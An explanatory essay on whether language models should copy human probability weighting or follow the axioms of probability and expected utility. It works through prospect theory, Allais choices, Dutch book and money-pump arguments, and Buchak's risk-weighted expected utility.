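# Should language models follow human probability weighting or the rules of probability?

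## What the two standards ask of a language model

Probability weighting is people's tendency, when choosing under risk, to act as if small stated probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Economists and psychologists have measured it for decades, mostly with simple money gambles. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people actually choose, represents it with a curve that turns each probability into a weight. Researchers now give language models the same gambles, and users ask them for odds and advice. Because a model learns from text that people wrote and, in most cases, from judgements of its answers, it may well have learned the human pattern. It can be held to a descriptive standard, under which its judgements or choices should match those people actually make, or to a normative standard, under which its probabilities should obey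 the axioms of probability and its choices should follow a theory of rational choice, usually expected utility.

Suppose someone can choose between a sure $20 and a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of paying $1,000 and otherwise pays nothing. The ticket's expected value is 1% of $1,000, or $10, so anyone who goes by expected value takes the $20. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) estimated the parameters of prospect theory from people's choices. With those parameters, the ticket is worth about $37 to a typical chooser, who therefore turns down the $20. Both choosers can know that the ticket has a 1% chance of winning and still choose differently.

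### Probability axioms and expected utility

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published the standard axioms of probability in 1933. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* presents them, a probability function P over events has to satisfy these conditions:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
- P(Ω) = 1, where Ω is the set of all possibilities.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both happen.

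Under the rules of probability, P(not A) = 1 − P(A), so a model that puts a lottery ticket's chance of winning at 1% must put its chance of losing at 99%. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability function agrees with all of them. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. If the ticket's actual chance of winning is 1%, a forecaster who gives it a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing is coherent but badly wrong. Calibration, the agreement of stated probabilities with observed frequencies, is a separate test that requires data on actual outcomes. The usual argument for coherence is that someone with incoherent probabilities can be led to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

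For choices, the simplest rule is to multiply each payoff by its probability and add up:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Expected utility replaces each payoff x with its utility u(x), a number for how much the outcome is worth to the chooser:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If the utility function u flattens out as sums grow, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and the chooser will trade a gamble for a sure amount smaller than its expected value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing suitable means to whatever ends one has, although it has serious rivals.

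Expected utility theory does not by itself settle the choice between the ticket and the $20. Someone who needs exactly $1,000 by Friday to keep a flat, and for whom $20 changes nothing, can take the ticket and still maximise expected utility. The theory requires only that the weight given to each outcome's utility equal the outcome's probability.

### The weighting function

Prospect theory drops that restriction. It also measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, typically the status quo, where the usual economic applications of expected utility look at total wealth. A gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing has the value w(p) × v(x). Here v is a value function, which does the work of utility, and w is the probability weighting function. Tversky and Kahneman gave it this form:

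w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) sets the curvature. When γ is 1, the formula becomes w(p) = p, so there is no distortion. As γ falls below 1, the formula gives more weight to small probabilities and less to moderate and large ones.

Their estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three sessions, each student used a computer to compare gambles with a series of sure amounts. The computer then offered a second, more closely spaced series around the point where the student had switched between the gamble and the sure amount. They took the midpoint between the lowest sure amount accepted and the highest rejected as the gamble's cash equivalent. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The median exponent of the value function was 0.88, so v(x) = x^0.88 for gains.

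For the lottery ticket, 0.01^0.61 is about 0.0603 and 0.99^0.61 is about 0.9939. Their sum is 1.0541, which becomes 1.0903 when raised to the power 1/0.61. Dividing gives

w(0.01) = 0.0603 / 1.0903 ≈ 0.055

w(0.99) = 0.9939 / 1.0903 ≈ 0.912

A 1% chance of a gain thus gets a weight 5.5 times its probability, while a 99% chance gets one almost eight percentage points below its probability. The loss parameter distorts these probabilities less, giving weights of about 0.040 for 1% and 0.945 for 99%. The ticket's value is 0.055 × 1,000^0.88, or about 24, compared with 20^0.88, or about 14, for the sure $20. A value of 24 corresponds to the $37 above.

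This arithmetic is less exact than it looks. Tversky and Kahneman said their formula was a good approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and the ticket's probability is outside that range. Their data include a few gambles at 1%. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10 and a 1% chance of $400 at $12, while the fitted formula implies about $7 and $15. So at 1% the formula gets the size of the effect about right, but not the exact values.

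Further out the trouble grows. Tversky and Kahneman themselves remarked that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. A popular alternative curve comes from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, who derived it from axioms about preferences:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

This curve always crosses the diagonal at 1/e, or about 0.37, giving extra weight to smaller probabilities and less weight to larger ones. With α = 0.65, Prelec's illustrative value, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.067, not far from the earlier 0.055. For one chance in a million, however, Prelec's curve gives about 0.004, roughly eighteen times the 0.0002 from the 1992 formula. On Prelec's curve, doubling that chance to two in a million raises the weight by only a fifth, which fits the common feeling that the two are much the same. Anyone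 who wants a model to weight rare catastrophes as people do would first have to decide which of these curves describes people, and experiments seldom include such extreme probabilities.

Within the ordinary range, the bent probability weighting curve produces what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. Their median cash equivalents for gambles with $100 at stake show this pattern.

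| Gamble | Expected value | Median cash equivalent | Risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | seeking |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | averse |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | averse |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | seeking |

In the top row, as with a lottery ticket, people pay more than the odds justify for a small chance of a large gain. In the third row, as with insurance, they give too much weight to a small chance of a loss, and will pay $8 to avoid an expected loss of $5. In the other two rows, the outcome is likely but not certain, and people give it less weight than its probability. As a result, they settle for too little in place of a likely gain, and they gamble when facing a likely loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern.

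Twenty-five students are weak evidence for a claim about people in general, and the experimenters paid them a flat fee regardless of their choices. But later work supports the same shape. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in Beijing, where students in the high-stakes condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, they still priced a 5% chance of winning at three times its expected value. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the original 1979 questions with 4,098 participants in 19 countries. The results held for 94% of the items, though the effects were somewhat weaker.

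The size of the distortion is much less settled. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average sensitivity to probability of 0.68, where 1 again means no distortion. (They combined several formulas, so the figure is not strictly the γ of 1992.) They estimated a 99.2% probability that a new study would find a value below 1. But the estimates varied widely, and the characteristics of the studies, such as the subject pool or the country, explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity. The best predictor was the method experimenters used to elicit choices. The direction of human weighting is about as well established as anything in the field, but a model following the descriptive standard has no single human γ to match.

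### Judgement, weight and utility

A probability judgement states how likely an event is, while a decision weight is how much an outcome counts in a choice. The two are easy to confuse, partly because writers on the subject often say that people "overestimate" small probabilities when they mean that people overweight them. In the 1992 experiment, the screen displayed each gamble's probabilities and expected value, so the students had nothing to estimate. The median student still valued a gamble with a 5% chance of winning and an expected value of $5 at $14. Similarly, someone can know that a chance is 1% and weight it as 5.5%. Researchers disagree about why people do this and whether it is a mistake.

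The axioms of probability apply to judgements. If a model stated a 5.5% chance of winning and a 91.2% chance of losing, it would be incoherent, since they add up to 96.7%. The same figures don't contradict each other as decision weights, because they belong to different gambles. In the 1992 version of the theory, the weight of 0.912 applies when the better outcome has a 99% chance. For the ticket, the prize gets a weight of 0.055 and the outcome of nothing gets the remainder, 0.945. Tversky and Kahneman point to abundant evidence that people's probability estimates also break the rules of probability theory. We can test for incoherent judgements by asking for a probability, but testing for probability weighting requires observing a choice.

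The curvature of utility also affects the choice, and it can hide the effect of the weights. For someone who has the 0.88 exponent but weights probabilities correctly, the ticket is worth about $5, less than its expected value. With the human weights and no curvature, it is worth about $55, and with both the human weights and the 0.88 exponent, about $37. If the curvature is stronger, so that utility is the square root of the payoff, the ticket is worth only about $3 even with the human weights. Someone with those preferences takes the sure $20, as would someone who goes by expected value. A model's choice of the $20 therefore doesn't show that it weights probabilities linearly.

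Telling weights from utilities requires a set of choices, and the French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known set in 1953. The first pair of options is $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second pair is an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain million in the first pair and the chance of $5 million in the second. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Tversky, 17 of 29 subjects made both choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017).

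If the utility of winning nothing is zero, then under expected utility, taking the certain million implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million). Taking the chance of $5 million implies the opposite. No utility function, however curved, allows both choices. A weighting function can, provided that the step from 99% to certainty carries more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. With γ = 0.61, the steps have weights of about 0.088 and 0.009. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, define the weighting function so that an event has greater impact when it turns impossibility into possibility than when it makes a possible outcome more likely. The ticket does the former by raising the chance from zero to 1%.

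### How models learn, and the jobs they do

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then usually train it on example conversations so that it follows instructions. Feedback training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate scoring model. In some versions of feedback training, another AI system supplies the judgements instead of people. Many recent models are reasoning models, which also go through reinforcement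 learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and learn to work through a problem at length before they reply. Developers train conversational models mainly to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Neither standard is an explicit target of these training stages. Pretraining favours whatever people tend to write, which includes enthusiasm for lotteries as well as textbooks on expected value. Feedback training favours whatever the raters like. Practice on checkable problems should favour correct arithmetic, but a choice between a ticket and $20 can't be checked in that way. The trained model's choices therefore have to be measured. The probabilities a language model states can also be confused with the probabilities it computes for each possible next token, a problem that does not arise with people. When a model writes that the ticket has a 1% chance,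 its probability judgement is the 1%, whatever probability it computed for those words.

The evidence on language models concerns three jobs: stating probabilities, choosing or advising for someone, and simulating people.

A language model states probabilities when it answers questions such as how likely a drug is to cause a side effect or a candidate is to win. The answer involves no payoff, so utilities and decision weights have no obvious place in it. An auditor can check whether the probabilities are consistent with one another (coherence) and whether they match how often the events happen (calibration). The auditor can also compare them with the probabilities people would give, which may lead to a different verdict.

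When a language model chooses for someone or advises them, it has to consider that person's payoffs as well as the probabilities. To recommend the ticket or the $20, it needs some estimate of what $1,000 would mean to the user. It also has to treat the user's decision weights either as part of what the user wants or as a distortion that keeps the user from choosing it. How it treats them matters in practice because the fourfold pattern applies to insurance, so the treatment affects whether the model should advise someone to buy a policy, and at what price.

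A language model that simulates people stands in for survey respondents, experimental subjects or households in an economic model. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 this way in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*. One of their tests was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. They told GPT-4 to impersonate a human called Jerry, collected its responses to each possible offer, and trained a simulated player to imitate them. This player rejected offers below about 20%, broadly in line with studies of human players, who often refuse less than $3 out of $10. A player trained only to maximise its own money accepted any split. The game is well known, though, so GPT-4 may have been repeating published results from its training text.

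A good simulation of the choice between the ticket and the $20 would give the share of some population that takes the ticket, rather than a single typical answer. The 25 students in the 1992 study differed a good deal. On average, they priced a gamble above its expected value in 78% of the cases with a small chance of a gain and in 20% of those with a small chance of a loss. For one student, the figures were 16% and 80%.

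## Sure-loss arguments for the normative standard

People break the rules of probability in their estimates and the rules of expected utility in their choices, so the normative standard needs an argument. The oldest is that an opponent can arrange deals on which someone who breaks the rules will lose money whatever happens. Philosophers have one version for probabilities and another for choices. The first doesn't count against human decision weights, and whether the second does depends on disputed assumptions about planning.

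### The Dutch book theorem

The English philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the sure-loss argument in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked it out in 1937. Both assume that someone whose degree of belief in an event is q considers q dollars a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, and will either buy or sell the bet at that price. According to the Dutch book theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, whenever a set of such prices violates the probability axioms, some combination of bets at those prices loses money for one side in every possible case.

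Suppose a model uses the human decision weights for 1% and 99% as its prices for bets on the lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning. It will buy or sell for 5.5 cents a bet that pays $1 if the ticket wins, and for 91.2 cents a bet that pays $1 if the ticket loses. An opponent buys both bets for 96.7 cents. Exactly one of them pays, so the model pays out $1 and loses 3.3 cents whether or not the ticket wins. If the two prices added up to more than $1, the opponent would sell both bets to the model instead.

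Similar arguments work for the other axioms. If the model charges less than $1 for a bet that is sure to pay $1, the opponent buys it and keeps the difference. If the model sets a negative price, it pays the opponent to take a bet that can't lose money. And if A and B cannot both happen, but the model's price for a bet on "A or B" differs from the sum of its prices for separate bets on A and B, the opponent buys whichever is cheaper, the single bet or the pair, and sells the other to the model.

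John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss. If every price equals the event's probability under a single probability function, each bet has an expected gain of zero under that function, and so does any finite combination of them. A combination that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, which is a contradiction. Without the converse, the theorem would give no reason to obey the axioms, since obeying them might not prevent a sure loss. Coherence prevents only guaranteed losses, however. The coherent forecaster who gives the ticket a 40% chance would still lose an average of 39 cents on each 40-cent bet that pays $1 if the ticket wins.

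### Objections to the betting argument

Nobody has to bet. An incoherent agent can turn the opponent away, or may never meet one. If the trouble with incoherence were only the money, this objection would succeed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants it against the simplest form of the argument. The usual reply goes back to Ramsey, who complained that an incoherent person's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The model above values the two bets at 96.7 cents when it considers them one at a time. Together they are a certain dollar. On this reading, the loss only dramatises the fact that the model has put two values on the same thing. (Researchers have since measured how much such books would earn against real models.)

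That reply also assumes what is often called the package principle, that bets acceptable individually are acceptable together. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might stake $2 on either of two bets but refuse to stake all $4 and risk having to walk home. Defenders answer by keeping the stakes small or by stating them in units of utility. The first answer is reasonable for the 3.3 cents above. But even with utilities, the argument must assume that the values of separate bets add up.

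The philosopher Alan Hájek raised a different problem. The opponent who bought the model's pair of bets for 96.7 cents could instead have sold it the pair at that price, and the model would then have made a certain 3.3 cents. Every Dutch book has a corresponding "good book", so it is unclear why incoherence should be treated as a threat rather than an opportunity. Hájek's solution is to assume that agents accept any bet that looks fair or better than fair, instead of only fair ones. Coherent agents can then also make sure gains, for instance by buying a bet on each side of a question for less than their own prices, but only incoherent agents accept sure losses.

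More fundamentally, Brian Hedden objected in 2013 that the link between belief and price already assumes that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1, which is part of what the argument is meant to prove. In the ticket example, the standard calculation finds that 5.5 cents is a fair price for the bet on winning by weighing a gain of 94.5 cents, with probability 0.055, against a loss of 5.5 cents, with probability 0.945. But the model's stated probability of losing was 0.912. If the model uses its own two probabilities, its fair price is 0.055/0.967, or about 5.7 cents, for the bet on winning and 0.912/0.967, or about 94.3 cents, for the bet on losing. These prices add up to $1, so the opponent gains nothing.

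The axioms also require full confidence in every logical truth. Someone who knows that a formula is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but not which, is therefore incoherent if they assign it a probability of 50%, even though that may be the sensible response to their evidence. For this reason, many philosophers treat coherence as an ideal that a reasoner with limited time can sensibly fall short of. Limited time doesn't excuse incoherence about the ticket, because checking the sum takes one addition.

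### Accuracy without bets

The American philosopher James Joyce did not use prices in his 1998 paper, "A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism". He considered how far a set of probabilities lies from the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what does not. A common penalty is the sum of the squared gaps, and a lower penalty means greater accuracy. The model's probabilities of winning and losing add up to 0.033 less than 1, and the second pair below splits that shortfall evenly between them.

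| Stated probabilities of winning and losing | Penalty if the ticket wins | Penalty if it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 and 0.912 | 1.7248 | 0.0108 |
| 0.0715 and 0.9285 | 1.7242 | 0.0102 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 1.9602 | 0.0002 |

The coherent pair in the second row is closer to the truth than the incoherent pair, however the ticket turns out. De Finetti had proved that, when squared gaps measure distance from the truth, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is closer in every case. He also proved that no coherent set has any alternative that is closer in every case. Joyce extended the first result to a family of measures and used it to argue that an incoherent believer is needlessly far from the truth, even in a world without bookmakers.

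The improvement is only about 0.0005, and it doesn't make the forecasts sensible. If the ticket's chance of winning really is 1%, the third row has the lowest average penalty, about 0.020 compared with 0.027 for the coherent second row. Moving from the second row to the third requires knowledge of the lottery, which no argument for coherence can provide.

The accuracy argument also depends on how inaccuracy is measured. Suppose three horses run and a forecaster gives each a one-third chance of winning. If we add up the absolute gaps between forecast and outcome, instead of the squared gaps, the winner contributes 2/3 and each loser 1/3, for a total of 4/3. A forecaster who gives every horse a zero chance, even though one must win, gets a lower and therefore better total of 1 whichever horse wins. Defenders of the argument reply that a measure doesn't track accuracy if it rewards forecasters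 for stating probabilities they don't hold. Critics suspect that choosing measures this way favours coherence from the start. The argument still suits a model that states probabilities but places no bets, because it doesn't need to link beliefs to betting prices.

### Dominated gambles and rank-dependent weights

These arguments do not apply to a chooser who has human decision weights and coherent beliefs. Asked about the ticket, that chooser accurately and coherently gives it a 1% chance of winning and a 99% chance of losing. They would pay 5.5 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the ticket wins, but this price implies a belief of 5.5% only if we assume that prices reveal beliefs. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes the assumption explicit in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018): the bettor is risk-neutral and has a utility that rises in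 proportion to some quantity, such as money. People who weight probabilities are not risk-neutral, so an argument against their weights has to start from their choices.

The easiest case concerns weights applied to each probability separately. Put 100 numbered balls in an urn. One gamble pays $100 on ball 1 or ball 2. The other pays $100 on ball 1 and $99 on ball 2. The second gamble never pays more than the first and sometimes pays $1 less, so the first dominates it. Now score both with γ = 0.61, valuing money linearly:

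- 2% chance of $100: 0.081 × 100 ≈ 8.1
- 1% chance of $100 and 1% chance of $99: 0.0553 × 100 + 0.0553 × 99 ≈ 11.0

The dominated gamble scores much higher, and would still score higher if ball 2 paid only $47. The weighting curve rises steeply from zero and then flattens, so the first percentage point adds 0.055 to the weight and the second adds only 0.026. Two separate 1% chances therefore have a combined weight of 0.111, while a single 2% chance has a weight of 0.081, so describing one prize as two slightly different prizes makes it look better.

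Kahneman and Tversky knew of this problem in 1979, when their theory still weighted such gambles in this way. They proposed a preliminary editing stage in which people notice and discard dominated options, but acknowledged that this leaves indirect violations. For example, a third gamble, a 1% chance of $180, scores about 9.9. The chooser therefore prefers the $100-and-$99 gamble (11.0) to the $180 one, and the $180 one to the 2% chance of $100 (8.1). Yet when comparing the first and last of these directly, they spot the dominance and prefer the 2% chance of $100. Because these preferences run in a circle, the chooser is open to a money pump, in which they pay a little for each preferred swap and end up with their original gamble, less three payments.

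A chooser who looks ahead can stop this simple pump by refusing one of the trades. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends such pumps for expected utility, gives a version that foresight doesn't stop. Suppose the chooser holds the $100-and-$99 gamble and knows that an exploiter will offer the $180 gamble and then, if the chooser refuses it, the 2% chance of $100. The chooser knows they would accept the 2% chance at the last step, so they would take the $180 gamble at the step before. Foreseeing this, they will pay a small fee at the outset to keep their current gamble and end the trading, even though they could have kept it for free by declining every offer.

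The Australian economist John Quiggin removed the problem at its source in 1982 with rank-dependent weighting, which applies the curve to the chance of getting at least a given amount. For a gamble that pays x with probability p, a smaller prize y with probability q, and otherwise nothing, the value is

V = w(p + q) × v(y) + w(p) × (v(x) − v(y))

The chooser first counts the smaller prize, weighted by the chance of getting at least that much, then adds the extra value of the larger prize, weighted by the chance of getting it. The $100-and-$99 gamble now scores 0.0811 × 99 + 0.0553 × 1, or about 8.08, just below the 8.11 for the 2% chance of $100. In general, improving a prize or the chance of reaching it can never lower the total, because w rises with probability. Tversky and Kahneman adopted this method in 1992, applying it separately to gains and losses, and γ = 0.61 is an estimate for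 that version. A language model can therefore copy the human weights as they are now usually modelled without having to choose dominated gambles.

Rank dependence also changes the prices in the Dutch book example. Suppose the chooser ranks all outcomes on one scale and values money linearly. If they sell the $1 bet on the ticket's winning for a price s, they end up with s − 1 if it wins and s if it loses. Their 99% chance of the extra dollar gets a weight of 0.912, so they need at least 1 − 0.912, or 8.8 cents, to sell. They need at least 94.5 cents to sell the bet on losing. They buy the two bets for at most 96.7 cents in total but sell them for no less than $1.03, so an opponent cannot make money from the pair.

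### The Allais choices and the independence axiom

The second step in the argument against probability weighting concerns the axiom that rank-dependent choosers give up. Maurice Allais's two pairs of options illustrate this axiom most clearly when 100 equally likely tickets determine the prizes.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
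| Gamble with an 89% chance of $1M | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| 11% chance of $1M | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5M | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million under both options in the first pair (the top two rows) and nothing under both options in the second. The two pairs differ only in this last column. The independence axiom requires that a part common to both options make no difference: for any probability p above 0, X is at least as good as Y exactly when a p chance of X (otherwise Z) is at least as good as a p chance of Y (otherwise Z). Here p is 0.11, X is a certain $1 million, Y is a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and Z is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Anyone who takes the certain million in the first pair and the chance of $5 million in the second violates the axiom, because their preference between X and Y changes with Z.

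No utility function allows both choices under expected utility. With rank-dependent weights and γ = 0.61, a person makes both choices if they value $5 million between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million, with the utility of nothing set at zero. These weights don't always produce both choices, since a person with a value exponent of 0.88 values $5 million about 4.1 times as much as $1 million and takes the riskier option both times.

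Allais thought that consistency required a complete and transitive ordering of gambles and respect for dominance, but nothing as strong as independence. Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave expected utility its best-known axioms, made the Allais choices himself when Allais put them to him in Paris in 1952, but he later decided that he had made an error and changed his preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth MacCrimmon showed business executives in 1968 where their choices broke various axioms and gave them arguments for and against each axiom. The executives tended to correct their violations of transitivity and dominance, but many kept their Allais choices.

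### A money pump against the Allais choices

A money pump would give Savage's side firmer support than reflection does. Gustafsson builds one from the Allais preferences alone. In a version with figures added, a fair coin decides whether the chooser holds an 11% chance of $1 million (heads) or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million and an 89% chance of $1 million (tails). After the toss, an exploiter offers, for $100, to swap this for a 10% chance of $5 million on heads or a certain $1 million on tails. An Allais chooser values the new option at over $100 more in both cases, and so pays.

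Before the toss, the chooser has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, whether they make both swaps or neither. They have therefore paid $100 without changing their overall prospects.

Before the toss, the exploiter could also offer to make no swaps for $50. The chooser knows the whole arrangement in advance, and the outcome depends on how they plan.

A naive chooser picks whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether they will keep to it. They turn down the $50 deal because refusing both swaps gives them the same gamble for free. But once the coin lands, they prefer the swap, and they pay $100.

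A sophisticated chooser reasons backwards from the end of the tree. They foresee paying $100 whichever way the coin lands, so they would rather pay $50 to be rid of the offers. That still leaves them $50 poorer in every case than if they had declined everything.

A resolute chooser decides before the toss which swaps, if any, improve the whole gamble by more than they cost, and sticks to that decision afterwards. Making both swaps never improves the gamble by more than they cost, so the exploiter cannot get a sure profit.

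The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), arguing that resolute choosers do better by their own standards than sophisticated ones, who pay to guard against their own later choices. The economist Mark Machina had argued in 1989 that the money-pump argument assumes what it is meant to prove. It treats the chooser after the coin toss as if the other outcome had never been possible. But someone who violates independence cares about how outcomes fit together across the whole gamble, so a risk they have already borne can still matter to them. Machina's example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the loser points out that she prefers tossing to giving, but she does not toss again, and few people would call her inconsistent.

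Gustafsson replies to several forms of resoluteness. If resolute choosers refuse the swap while still preferring it, all things considered, they act against their own preferences, which is irrational. If they change their preferences when they adopt the plan, they concede that the original preferences were the problem. And if they come to care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, they give weight to a sunk cost, because the reasons for the plan before the toss no longer apply after it. He admits that this last reply restricts what a person may rationally want, which a purely formal decision theory does not do.

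That admission matters for the Allais case. Independence requires a chooser comparing two options at a single moment to ignore tickets that carry the same prize in both. The pump relies on a further principle, that after the toss the chooser should ignore branches of the tree they can no longer reach. Anyone who finds the first restriction unpersuasive has similar grounds for doubting the second, as the mother with the treat suggests. The philosopher Lara Buchak has gone further and defended rank-dependent weights as a rational attitude to risk. Wlodek Rabinowicz, who in *Money Pump with Foresight* built a pump in which the exploiter keeps making offers, also questioned whether an exploitable chooser must be irrational. The pump does show that Allais choosers are at a practical disadvantage, because they need some way to bind themselves to a plan and expected-utility maximisers don't.

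### Whether exploitability forces expected utility

Writers on AI safety have often made a much stronger claim, that theorems prove any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited, and have concluded that advanced AI systems will end up as maximisers. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none that proves such agents can be exploited. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. This theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain probabilities, not preferences. Money pumps concern preferences, but they are arguments whose premises can be denied, such as the ban on resolute choice.

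Thornley's own target is completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This is a preference gap rather than indifference, because the extra dollar would decide the choice if the person were exactly indifferent. An agent can avoid being money-pumped through such gaps by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided the agent has foresight and its strict preferences are transitive.

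This does little to defend probability weighting. A rank-dependent chooser has no gaps in their preferences, because the formula gives every gamble a value. An Allais chooser who refuses a swap after the toss acts against a strict preference, unlike someone who refuses to swap between the egg and the album. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms depend on completeness. That is true of the pump for the full independence axiom, which expected utility requires, but Gustafsson does not list completeness among the premises of the pump against the Allais choices.

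A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, tests the broader claim with a game. A player may pass and get 0, or name a whole number. The player gets −1 if the number matches a hidden one and 1 otherwise. Passing is not dominated, because any number the player names might be the hidden one. But no expected-utility maximiser passes. There are infinitely many numbers, so whatever the player's probabilities and utilities, some number is unlikely enough to make the bet worth taking. Avoiding dominated strategies therefore doesn't always make an agent a maximiser. The example relies on infinitely many possibilities, and the post leaves open whether the claim holds for games of bounded length.

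A language model's circumstances affect which kind of chooser it can be. If it receives each offer in a new conversation with no record of earlier ones, it can't follow a plan or foresee later offers. With Allais preferences, it would pay for the swap on heads in one conversation and for the swap on tails in another. But Gustafsson counts a money pump as evidence of irrational preferences only if the agent knows the whole arrangement in advance, so these losses could reflect the model's lack of memory rather than its probability weighting.

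## Are human probability weights errors or reasonable attitudes?

An agent who can escape a money pump still needs a reason to weight probabilities as people do. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that unequal weights can express a reasonable attitude to risk. Some psychologists think such weights help a noisy or hurried mind choose well. Others object to linear weights because following them leads to strange choices when a tiny chance carries an enormous payoff. But many economists regard human weights as mistakes that an adviser should correct.

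### Weights as an attitude to risk

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities. As Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains, a person also has to settle how much the better outcomes of a gamble count relative to the worse ones. A risk function r records the answer. With outcomes ordered from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), and Pᵢ the probability of getting xᵢ or better,

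REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(Pₙ) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

The function has to start at r(0) = 0, end at r(1) = 1 and never fall in between. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

Buchak's theory is formally the same as John Quiggin's rank-dependent theory, as Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, but Buchak offers it as an account of how rational people may choose. Quiggin interpreted the weights as optimistic or pessimistic beliefs that depart from the known probabilities, which makes them errors almost by definition. In Buchak's account, the chooser believes that the lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning but has other reasons for giving that chance a different weight.

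For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)), where p is the chance of the better one. Buchak's usual example of a risk-avoidant function is r(p) = p². If money has linear utility, the ticket with a 1% chance of $1,000 is then worth 0.0001 × 1,000, or 10 cents, compared with about $55 under the human weights. For a 1% chance of losing $1,000, the better outcome is losing nothing, which has a 99% chance and a weight of 0.9801, so the gamble is worth −1,000 + 980.10, or −$19.90. This person would pay almost double the expected loss for insurance and next to nothing for a lottery ticket, whereas many people overpay for both.

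The difference comes from the shape of the curve. The function p² lies below the diagonal everywhere between 0 and 1, so it shrinks every chance of doing better than the worst outcome. The human curve lies above the diagonal at small probabilities and below it at larger ones. *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2018) found this inverse-S shape on average in a representative household survey that used lotteries with real money.

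Buchak draws her main support from the Allais choices, in which many people take $1 million for certain but then prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. She writes in *Replies to Commentators* (2017) that these choices require a convex function, one that grows steeper as p rises, like p², but the human curve also allows them and isn't convex. They require only that the step from 99% to certainty add more weight than the step from 10% to 11%, which is true of both curves (0.0199 against 0.0021 for p²). We therefore can't use the Allais choices to distinguish a cautious person from one with human weights, but we can use the price each would pay for a lottery ticket.

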